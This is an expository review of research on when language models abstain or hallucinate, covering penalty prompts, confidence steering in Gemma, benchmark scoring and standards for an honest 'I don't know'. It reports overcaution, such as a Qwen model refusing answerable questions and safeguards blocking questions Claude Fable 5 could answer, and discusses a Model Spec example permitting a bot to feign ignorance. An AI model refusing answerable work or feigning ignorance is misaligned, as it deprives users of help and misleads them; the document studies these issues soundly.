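In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues gave the SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked the questions as written and again with an open rubric that set the credit for abstaining, t, at 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9, equivalent to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9.

With one exception, the models abstained more often as the threshold rose, but they still answered far too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better to refuse every question. A negative score at L = 3 means that more than a quarter of a model's answers were wrong, although the rubric made answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. At L = 9, more than a tenth were wrong.

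A simple consistency check improved these scores. Each model answered the question twice, independently, and then judged whether its two responses agreed. If they did, the system released the first one, and otherwise it abstained. At t = 0, where abstaining earns nothing, the model instead picked the better of its two responses. The table shows average scores without the check and then with it:

| Model | No rubric, L = 0 | No rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
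|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The difference between the first two columns is the error rate without a rubric. For GPT-5, the check cut errors from 44% to 14% but also cut correct answers from 49% to 42%.

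The check is a filter around the model. The model compares its own answers, but a fixed rule outside the model decides what the user sees, much as a threshold on semantic entropy would with two samples. At L = 1, the filter alone did about as well as the rubric alone, or better. GPT-5 scored 0.28 with the filter and 0.18 with the rubric, while Grok 4 scored 0.21 and 0.22. Every model did best with both.

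But two matching answers are not enough evidence for a strict threshold. If we rescore the filtered answers from the no-rubric test at L = 3, Gemini 3 Pro gets about 0.34, GPT-5 about zero, and the other two below zero.

The models had some ability to choose which questions to decline. Without a rubric, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about 33% of the questions and got about 55% of its answers right. Telling it to guess raised its accuracy across all questions by nine percentage points. If the instruction changed nothing else, Claude got only about 27% of the previously declined questions right.

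### Models that ignore the penalty

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded much less to stated penalties. They tested ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). The prompt stated a penalty for errors, which ranged up to 100 points. Abstention and the models' stated confidence hardly changed over this range. Telling the models to use that confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

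The researchers then applied Chow's rule outside the models, using each model's stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. On a scale adjusted for the penalty, GPT-5-mini rose from −0.54 to −0.09 and Gemini 3 Flash from −0.52 to −0.17.

This shows that the models had not acted on the confidence they reported, but it doesn't show that the reported confidence was accurate. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 0.91 and had a calibration error of 0.84. Even with the outside rule, all ten models scored below zero, the score for refusing every question. At a penalty of 10 the threshold is already 0.91, so the improvement may come largely from withholding more answers.

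The wording of the incentive may explain part of the difference from Kalai and colleagues' results. Their rubric offered credit for abstaining, while Wang and colleagues announced a penalty for errors. The two are mathematically equivalent, but a model may respond to them differently. However, Kalai and colleagues saw similar performance when they tried the penalty wording in a small side test, so the choice of questions and models probably matters too.

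### Announcing payoffs and asking for confidence

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. They prompted the model to state its confidence, told it the payoffs for correct answers, errors and abstentions, and gave it five short principles about honesty, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The standard payoffs were 1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 0.4 for "I don't know", which imply a confidence threshold of 0.7. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess to see whether the model had withheld a right or a wrong answer.

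In one test on PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, they gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs:

| Payoffs (correct, wrong, abstain) | Threshold under Chow's rule | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 10% |
| 1, −100, 0.4 | 0.994 | 47% | 9% |
| 1, −1, 40 | Always abstain | 78% | 32% |

Raising the penalty a hundredfold had no visible effect on GPT-5 mini. Raising the reward for abstaining had a large effect, but the model still gave most of its correct answers, even though each earned 1 point and abstaining would have earned 40. It evidently did not calculate which choice had the higher expected score. The announced payoffs seem to have worked more like a general encouragement to abstain.

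Even so, the full prompt led to reasonably well-chosen refusals. Zong and colleagues compared it with an external threshold on stated confidence, set so that the model answered the same share of PopQA questions under both methods. Their selection score is the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of right answers withheld, so random refusals would score zero.

| Model | Coverage | Risk, external threshold | Risk, I-CALM | Selection score, external threshold | Selection score, I-CALM |
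|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56.4% | 32.3% | 35.5% | 0.482 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 70.6% | 33.0% | 32.2% | 0.328 | 0.380 |
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 57.1% | 51.5% | 0.275 | 0.490 |

The researchers report that the selection score improved by 28.7% on average. That figure averages changes of −8%, +16% and +78% across three models, so it depends mostly on Llama, the weakest of them. The external threshold was better for GPT-5 mini.

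Removing any part of the prompt lowered GPT-5 mini's selection score. Removing the request for confidence reduced coverage from 56% to 25% and the score from 0.44 to 0.30. Removing the payoffs raised coverage to 76% but reduced the score to 0.33. But the selection score also depends on how often a model abstains, since a model that almost always or almost never answers scores near zero. When Zong and colleagues plotted risk against abstention for all the versions they tried, the points lay close to a single curve. The parts of the prompt may therefore mostly affect how cautious the model is, and to a lesser extent how well it ranks its answers.

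A vaguer instruction made it harder to control how often models answered. When the prompt only told models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama answered 0.2%.

### Changing the confidence signal inside Gemma

These experiments don't establish what causes the models' behavior. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in a four-phase study, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They converted SimpleQA to multiple choice and gave 1,000 questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

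In the first phase, the models had to choose one of four options. The researchers recorded the recalibrated probability of the chosen option, and separately asked each model to rate its answer on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The second phase added a fifth option for abstaining and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. In the third phase, the researchers altered Gemma's activations while it did the same task. In the fourth, the prompt stated a confidence threshold between 0 and 100%.

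GPT-4o's confidence in the first phase predicted whether it abstained in the second. According to the fitted curve, it was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. Confidence was a much better predictor than the topic of the question, the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, or how often GPT-4o got the question right over 20 runs with the options shuffled.

GPT-4o's success rate over 20 runs is a fairly direct measure of whether it can answer a question, yet that rate predicted its refusals poorly. The refusals were also badly targeted. GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them and got only 69.1% of the rest right. If the option to abstain didn't otherwise change its answers, it would have got about 60% of the declined questions right. GPT-4o used a confidence signal, but the signal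 did little to separate the questions it could answer from those it couldn't.

For the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly. On 25 of them, Gemma was much more likely to give its answer than to abstain, and on the other 25 it was only slightly more likely to. They subtracted the average activations for the second group from those for the first to get a "high confidence" direction, then added a small multiple of it to Gemma's activations on 500 other questions. Without any intervention, Gemma abstained on about 28% of these questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%.

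This is good evidence that something in the middle layers controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is confidence in the answer. The researchers built the direction from the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the abstention option (option 5), so it may partly represent a tendency to choose that option. They report that shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect. But they measured those shifts with the same gap, and Gemma abstains exactly when the gap is negative, so the 67% figure is weak evidence about the cause.

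The accuracy results support the same caution. As Gemma went from answering 33.5% of the questions to 93%, its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. The additional answers were therefore about 51% correct, not much worse than the ones it gave when pushed toward low confidence.

The fourth phase showed that instructions can partly control abstention. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it did not apply the threshold exactly. When the prompt asked for only 46% confidence, the model was as likely to abstain as to answer at a confidence of 80%. Gemma barely responded to the first version of the prompt. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used one that made it abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. A user who chooses a different wording may get much less control.

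Kumaran and colleagues also found that all four models' verbal confidence ratings helped predict refusals even after accounting for the option probabilities, although the ratings were worse than the probabilities at telling right answers from wrong ones. A simple probe could recover much of both measures from Gemma's activations just before it answered. This suggests that the model combines several signals to decide whether to abstain, including some that are not especially accurate.

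### A default refusal that familiar names switch off

Ferrando et al. studied a more specific signal, whether the model recognizes the person or thing a question is about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), they reported that models represent this recognition internally. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features, to find directions associated with known and unknown names of films, cities, players and songs.

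Changing these directions could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent attributes for unknown entities when it would otherwise have refused. The directions also disrupted the parts of the model that normally carry an entity's attributes to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but the directions they revealed also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando et al. suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. If so, training a model to abstain may only need to connect "I don't know" to a recognition signal learned in pretraining, rather than create self-assessment from scratch.

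Anthropic described a similar circuit in 2025, in its *Biology of a Large Language Model*. According to the summary in a forum post, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a "can't answer" response is active by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and features for known entities suppress it.

Anthropic's researchers suggest that many hallucinations occur when this suppression misfires. Suppose a model's training data often mentions that Ole Rømer measured the speed of light but never says when he died. If a user asks for the year of his death, his name is familiar enough to switch off the default refusal, and the model will most likely give a plausible year. A question about an unknown astronomer would be safer because the refusal would stay on.

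### Self-assessment or familiarity

These results have two possible explanations. A model may assess whether it has the answer, or it may react to a cue, such as a familiar name, and decline when the cue is too weak. Most of the evidence fits both. Models know more facts about familiar subjects, so either process would make refusals more common on questions they would get wrong. Abstaining more at a higher stated threshold also fits both, since a model could apply a stricter threshold to confidence or to familiarity.

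Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, divide the information used to predict errors into facts about the question, such as its topic or format, and facts about the particular model. They estimate how well a predictor could do from the question alone, subtract this from its total performance, and use the remainder as their measure of self-awareness. The measure is approximate because it assumes that the two contributions add up.

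They conclude that existing error detectors rely heavily on the question. In ParaRel, for example, LLaMA-3-8B gets nearly all questions right in some domains and nearly all wrong in others, so a detector can do well just by learning which domains are hard. R-Tuning's well-chosen refusals on ParaRel may therefore be partly due to this shortcut. The same goes for yes-or-no questions, which any model gets right about half the time by guessing.

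Familiarity doesn't fit neatly into this division. Whether a name is familiar depends on what a model has read, so familiarity counts as information about the model. But recognizing Rømer's name is different from knowing when he died, so a score that passes Seo and colleagues' test could measure only recognition.

The steering experiments by Ferrando et al. are the clearest evidence that familiarity influences refusal. They made a model refuse questions about entities it knew by changing a recognition signal, so its refusals can't depend only on checking whether it has the fact. The forum post reports that Gemma 2 2B, when prompted in Arabic, placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet steering its recognition features still worked. The model could therefore recognize an entity without having correct knowledge of it. These interventions show what can control a refusal, but ordinary refusals may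 also depend on other signals.

Some results suggest that the confidence signal reflects more than familiarity with the question. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues could read almost nothing about confidence from the activations at the end of the question, before the model had seen the options. If familiarity with the question were the whole signal, it should have been available by then. But they probed only one position, and the options contain names that can be familiar too. Their controls for other explanations were also limited, because their measure of topic kept only 23% of the variation between questions and they did not measure how often a name appeared in the training data.

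Zong and colleagues compared the most and least popular thirds of the subjects in PopQA. Adding a reward for abstaining, and then adding the principles, improved the model's choice of which questions to refuse in both groups. This at most suggests that the model responds to more than a broad difference between famous and obscure subjects, because popularity still varies within each third.

The evidence best supports a mixture of a default or learned tendency to refuse, a recognition signal that can override it, and some further information about the candidate answer. This mixture should work worst on obscure details about famous subjects, where the recognition signal is strong but the model may lack the fact. An external score such as semantic entropy could still help there. If a model guesses a different year each time it answers the question about Rømer, semantic entropy will be high no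 matter how familiar his name is.

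## How released models abstain in benchmarks and audits

Researchers could alter Gemma's confidence signal because Google publishes the model's weights. With most commercial models, outsiders see only the responses, so they can count how often a model declines to answer but usually can't tell whether a refusal comes from training, a hidden instruction or a filter.

The testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) has kept such a count since November 2025, when it launched a benchmark called AA-Omniscience. The first version had 6,000 questions in six areas, including law, health and software engineering. An AI agent writes the questions from reliable sources and people then review them, according to *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 1. The error penalty is therefore L = 1, and answering raises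 the expected score when confidence is above 50%.

### A hallucination rate that leaves out correct answers

Besides this net score, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports a hallucination rate, which it defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions).

The rate's denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate differs from risk (the share of a model's answers that are wrong) and from the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

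These measures can differ widely for the same model. At its highest effort setting, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right and has a net score of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. The other 9% are partial answers and abstentions. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or roughly 57%, while its risk is only about 13%.

The hallucination rate can also make a sensible model look bad. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a rate of 100%, because it never abstains on the questions it misses. But if it had a 90% chance of being right on each question, answering all of them was the best strategy at L = 1.

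Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, has the lowest hallucination rate on the current version of the test. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports a rate of 4.2% for November 7 and calls it the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of the questions correctly. Voss also writes that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time, but the rate's denominator includes only the questions the model did not answer correctly. If Carbon gets at least 45% right, it answers at most 2.3% of all questions wrongly, and its risk, the share of its answers that are wrong, is at most about 5%.

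Developers also use "hallucination rate" for other measures. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% later the same day. Artificial Analysis measured 51% for that model. OpenAI's figures are too far from 51% to be the same measure, so its 4.2% can't be compared with Carbon's.

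### From 88% to 4% in a year

These are some of the results since the benchmark began. Version 1.1 replaced the original questions in October 2026.

| Model | Tested | Version | Correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 1 | 56% | 88% |
| Grok 4.20 | Spring 2026 | 1 | – | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | By September 2026 | 1 | – | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 1 | 4 points above GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% |
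| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | November 2026 | 1.1 | At least 45% | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | Late 2026 | 1.1 | 79% | About 57% |

The lowest rate on the leaderboard was 28% at launch in November 2025. By spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Grok 4.20 at 17%, and by November Carbon had reached about 4%. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy in spring, at 57%, and the highest accuracy later rose to 79%.

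Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions and omits those that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. Most models score lower on it, so these comparisons probably understate the true rise in accuracy. The hallucination rate should change less, because it is calculated only from questions the model did not answer correctly.

Google's models changed the most. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports the 88% rate for Gemini 3 Pro. The model answered 56% of questions correctly, so per 100 questions it gave about 39 wrong answers and only about 5 partial answers or abstentions. Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, has a rate of about 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the model's higher overall ranking partly to fewer hallucinations.

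OpenAI's rate also fell, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) notes that accuracy also rose by four points. More frequent refusals alone could not have raised accuracy, so GPT-6 Astra must also have correctly answered some questions that GPT-5.6 Sol did not. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the 51% applies to an earlier model.

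Hallucination rates fell at the top of the leaderboard, but Anthropic's models went in the other direction. They led the net score when the benchmark launched because of their low hallucination rates. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June 2026, but Artificial Analysis (2026) credited its accuracy rather than its hallucination rate. Fable 5.2 has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%, about twice the best rate of November 2025.

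A poor model can also easily get a low rate. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard with a rate of 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Carbon's result is unusual because it combines a very low rate with a large share of correct answers.

The reasoning setting also seems to matter. When Carbon launched in October, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) reported a higher hallucination rate for Carbon than for Argon. That result probably came from the high setting, so 4.2% may not describe the model a particular user gets.

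### Rankings that depend on the penalty

In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Claude Fable 5.1 with Claude Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was more accurate but had a higher hallucination rate. The share of wrong answers and the scores below are calculated from the published accuracy and hallucination rate.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
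|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.2% | 23.8% | 72.6% | 67.2 | 43.4 | −4.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.4% | 22.0% | 63.6% | 65.4 | 43.4 | −0.6 |

Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more correct answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Fable 5, so the two models tie when the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1. Fable 5.1 scores higher below that penalty and Fable 5 above it. At L = 3, both would score slightly worse than a system that refused every question, much like the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested on SimpleQA with stated penalties.

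Among the current leaders, Fable 5.2 has a higher accuracy and a higher net score than Carbon. But by the same arithmetic, Carbon scores higher at any penalty above about 4, even if it gets only 45% of the questions right. At L = 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, Fable 5.2 would score about −29 and Carbon at least +24. This evidence favors Fable 5.2 for users who can easily check answers and Carbon for those who can't.

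### Have other benchmarks changed their scoring?

Nine of the ten benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' 2025 survey gave no credit for abstaining. AA-Omniscience, which appeared two months after their preprint, is the clearest example of a prominent benchmark that penalizes errors. It is one of the nine tests averaged in the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's overall ranking of models.

Version 5.0.1 of the Artificial Analysis index gives little weight to abstention. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and 1 minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. HLE-Diamond, a revised set of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, counts for another 10% and rewards only correct answers. A model that stops guessing on both tests can therefore gain at most 5 of the index's 100 points, and it loses credit for each guess that would have been correct.

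Combining accuracy with this hallucination rate can also lower a model's index when it answers one more question correctly. For example, a model might get 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and decline 9. Accuracy adds 7.9 points to its index, and the hallucination component adds 5 × 9/21, or 2.14, for a total of 10.04. If the model then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, the total becomes 8.0 + 5 × 8/20, or 10.00. The index falls because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly.

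The problem disappears for a model with few errors. With 60 right, 2 wrong and 38 declined, one more answer raises the index if it has more than about a 57% chance of being correct, which is close to the net score's 50% threshold. A correct answer never lowers the net score, and the net score is better for comparing abstention.

Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if the document meets every other requirement. This discourages invented facts in otherwise good work. But a model that declines the task presumably scores zero too, so a risky attempt can't score lower than abstaining.

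AA-Briefcase, which tests models on long office projects and counts for 15% of the index, gives them a tool for abandoning impossible tasks. The instructions add, "Do not use it to escape difficulty." The rule is reasonable for measuring how much work a model can do, but it requires models to persist where an honest assistant might admit that the job is beyond it. Voss wrote in November 2026 that scoring refusals alongside answers had not yet become standard across the industry, and these examples are consistent with that.

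### Questions with a missing piece

The questions in AA-Omniscience are clear and have known answers. Real users often leave out information needed to answer their questions, and the right response may then be to ask for it. AbstentionBench, the 2025 test that Pan and colleagues used to compare TIAR with TruthRL, includes questions with missing information.

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how much the missing information matters by asking five open models 142 factual questions from existing tests, both with and without each question's main subject. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They registered their hypotheses before scoring the responses.

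| Model | Asked for clarification or declined | Risk, full question | Risk, shortened question | Wrong answers without a hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 33.1% | 41.7% | 60.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 32.4% | 38.6% | 50.0% | 60.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 31.7% | 40.0% | 55.7% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 35.9% | 34.5% | 50.5% | 71.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 35.2% | 40.7% | 43.5% | 82.5% |
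| All five | 33.7% | 39.1% | 52.0% | 75.3% |

When a question's subject was removed, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer about a third of the time, and otherwise guessed. In 469 cases, a model answered both the full and the shortened version of a question. In 97 of these it got only the full version right, and in 20 only the shortened version, so removing the subject raised the error rate on these questions by about 16 percentage points.

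The wording of an answer was a poor guide to whether it was correct. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, meaning a phrase such as "I think" or "might". Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% compared with 40.2%), but the models hedged too rarely for this to help much. Used as a confidence score, the wording had an AUROC of 0.56, barely above chance. An operator who withheld every hedged answer would lose about 17% of the answers and reduce the error rate only from 44% to 40%.

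The models hedged their wrong answers at similar rates whether a question had been shortened to leave out its subject (27.3%) or was given in full (22.3%), and the difference could be due to chance. They mentioned the missing context or said which subject they had assumed in only 27 of 471 answers to shortened questions.

Some details of the study make these figures less certain. Some answers counted as unhedged contain weaker qualifiers such as "likely" and "generally", so 75.3% overstates the share of errors that the models presented as plain fact. The prompt also asked for accurate and concise answers, which may have discouraged hedging. Fourteen questions referred to answer options that the models were not given. Without those questions, the risk was lower but rose by a similar amount, from 34.1% to 48.8%.

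The graders also had trouble recognizing abstention. Both had marked many requests for clarification as wrong answers, so their close agreement hid the mistake. Sadi and colleagues found the problem in a later audit and relabeled 247 responses as abstentions. A benchmark with the same flaw would penalize a model for asking a sensible question.

All five models had reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and none was a leading commercial system. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, an audit by the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact, suggests that popular chatbots have a related weakness. Fact-checkers put 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks. Where the rules differ between the four UK nations, several chatbots gave a single answer as if it applied everywhere, instead of asking where the user lived or stating which nation they meant. The audit scores the communication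 of uncertainty as part of a wider transparency criterion, so it doesn't provide an abstention rate to compare with the other figures.

### Refusals that come from outside the model

Google may have trained Carbon to decline questions it would probably get wrong. Or it may have the model answer twice privately and abstain if the answers disagree, as in Kalai and colleagues' consistency check. Both designs could produce the same responses, and therefore the same hallucination rate. Artificial Analysis gives models no tools on this test, which makes a web search an unlikely explanation, but it can't see what happens on the provider's servers.

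Claude Fable's results involve more than one model. When Anthropic's safeguards flag a request as potentially harmful, they can send it to another Claude model. In Artificial Analysis's June 2026 test of Fable 5, this happened on 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions, and Artificial Analysis's score for Fable 5.2 also includes such a fallback. The published rate fairly describes what a customer gets with that setup, but not how well Fable judges its own knowledge.

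When no second model answers instead, a safeguard can cause a refusal unrelated to uncertainty. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when such refusals counted as failures. The model could evidently answer many of the blocked questions. On AA-Omniscience, such refusals would count as abstentions and could lower the hallucination rate even if the model were no better at assessing what it knows.

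Hidden components are less of a concern with open models, since anyone can run the weights without a filter. But Sadi and colleagues accessed all five of their open models through one cloud service, and they acknowledge that they can't separate the provider's influence from the models' own behavior.

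## What an honest "I don't know" requires

A system can make few errors at a reasonable coverage and still mislead people when it abstains. When a person says "I don't know", listeners normally conclude that the speaker has no reliable answer and would have shared one otherwise. They may then look the answer up, ask someone else or assume that nobody knows. A practical standard for language models is that "I don't know" is honest if users would be right to draw the same conclusions. This standard doesn't depend on whether a model has beliefs, so it applies to external thresholds as well as to trained abstention. It leads to five requirements:

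1. Abstention depends on the chance of being wrong, not on the topic or wording of the question.
2. The system abstains more readily when an error would cost more.
3. It doesn't say "I don't know" to questions it can answer.
4. The reason it gives is the true one: missing information, a false premise, low confidence or a policy.
5. It doesn't avoid errors by refusing almost everything.

### The chance of an error and its cost

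OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives two examples involving MD5, a function that turns any text into 32 random-looking characters. The MD5 result for "hello" appears all over the web, so a model may have memorized it, and OpenAI wants the model to answer. A model without tools has practically no chance of guessing the result for "gremlin", and OpenAI wants it to recommend a dedicated tool. The questions differ by one word, so a rule that treated all MD5 questions alike would get one of them wrong.

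An external threshold can separate known answers from guesses if its score ranks answers well, but some scores, such as token probabilities, also depend on wording. A model trained to assess itself may judge by whether a name is familiar rather than by whether it has the fact. Anthropic also treats being "calibrated" as part of the honesty it wants in its Claude models, according to the summary in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*.

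Whether a model should answer also depends on how much harm an error could do. A model that is 80% sure of a film's release year can reasonably give it to someone solving a crossword, but if it is 80% sure that two medicines are safe together, it should abstain or at least give a clear warning. OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty whenever this would or should change what the user does, and to take more care when a mistake could cause serious harm.

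A single external cut-off treats the questions about the film and the medicines alike, because the score measures only the chance of error. The operator would have to sort questions by their stakes and set a cut-off for each group. A trained model reads the whole conversation and could infer the stakes itself. But models have responded weakly and unevenly even to penalties stated in the prompt.

### Refusals that carry no information

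Suppose a model would get 60 of 100 questions right. One system built on it replaces 32 of the 40 wrong answers and 6 of the 60 right ones with "I don't know". When the user sees that reply, there is an 84% chance (32 out of 38) that the model's answer was wrong. A second system withholds all 40 wrong answers and 57 right ones. It gives no wrong answers, but the chance that a withheld answer was wrong is 41% (40 out of 97), barely above the 40% for all questions. Its refusals therefore reveal almost nothing about whether the model would have been right.

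A model misleads users when it refuses questions it can answer. The Qwen model that collapsed in Che and colleagues' experiment, for example, refused easy trivia questions it could still answer, so anyone who believed its refusals would have gone looking for answers it already had. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) also states that an unhelpful response is never "an automatically safe choice".

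A model that is wrong about nearly everything in a subject can honestly refuse nearly every question about it. Systems therefore don't all have to answer some minimum share of questions. Abstention is honest if most of the withheld answers would have been too unreliable to give. An operator with an external threshold can check this by grading the stored drafts. Trained abstention leaves no draft to grade, so someone has to ask again and make the model answer, or give the declined questions to a similar model that rarely abstains, as Mohamadi and colleagues did.

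### Giving the true reason

A user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pill is for. OpenAI considers "I can't answer that" a bad reply and prefers that the model say the label is hard to read and ask for the medicine's name. The model still abstains, but the user now knows how to get an answer.

An external threshold usually can't give the reason for an abstention, because a low confidence score can have several causes. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for popular colleges in Rochester, which could mean the city in New York or the one in Minnesota. If a model answered ten times, five times for each city, and the five answers for each city matched, the semantic entropy would be 1 bit. A strict filter would then return "I don't know", even though the model could answer correctly for either city and the only problem was the ambiguous question.

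Training can also merge different reasons into one phrase. For their logic puzzles, Mohamadi and colleagues told the model to output "I don't know" if it wasn't confident, if the problem seemed too complex or contradictory, or if it couldn't find a clear answer within 4,000 tokens. Some of the many refusals that cited time or effort may therefore have been following the instructions. But a user who saw only "I don't know" couldn't tell whether the puzzle was hard or impossible.

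Evaluations often don't distinguish between a model's reasons for abstaining. *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2026) instructs its grading model to count "I don't know", high uncertainty, stated assumptions and objections to the question all as abstention. A model could therefore score well while giving the wrong reason every time.

Sometimes a model withholds an answer because of a policy, and OpenAI and Anthropic have different rules for this case. OpenAI generally ranks refusing above lying, but if a straightforward answer would reveal protected information, the model should respond as if it didn't have that information. For example, OpenAI accepts "I'm not sure" as an answer from a bot named Fred whose developer wants to hide that it runs on GPT-4. Anthropic lets Claude keep its operator's instructions confidential, but if a user asks, Claude should acknowledge that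 they exist and must not deny it.

OpenAI has a serious argument for feigned ignorance. If a model refuses only when a user correctly guesses part of a secret, each refusal confirms the guess, and a patient user could reconstruct the whole text word by word. However, the model can often prevent this by refusing all such questions, whether the guess is right or wrong, as OpenAI has it do in a related example. Feigned ignorance should therefore be necessary only when a blanket refusal would also reveal something. The Fred example doesn't meet this condition, because the bot could decline to discuss which model it uses.

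These passages come from the October 2025 edition of the *Model Spec*. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* report an update in August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Both companies' documents describe intended behavior, so they aren't evidence of how the models behave.

### Training a model to say what is missing

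Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to explain its refusals. They used questions that are clearly worded but have no reliable answer. One question gives an equation for x and asks for x² + y without defining y. A good response to it declines and points out that y is missing, rather than declining and asking for something irrelevant.

The training had two stages. First, the model learned from about 4,600 worked examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3. Then came reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of them unanswerable. Apart from a point for correct formatting, the rewards were:

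| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" with the right explanation | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" without it | −1 | 0.3 |

A small language model judged whether each explanation matched a reference explanation, except in the final evaluation, where OpenAI's o4-mini did. The table below gives results on a test of about 2,900 questions from several subjects. Each result is a percentage of either the answerable or the unanswerable questions.

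| Model | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused and explained correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| Worked examples only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both stages, no reward for explaining | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
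| Both stages, with the reward for explaining (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |
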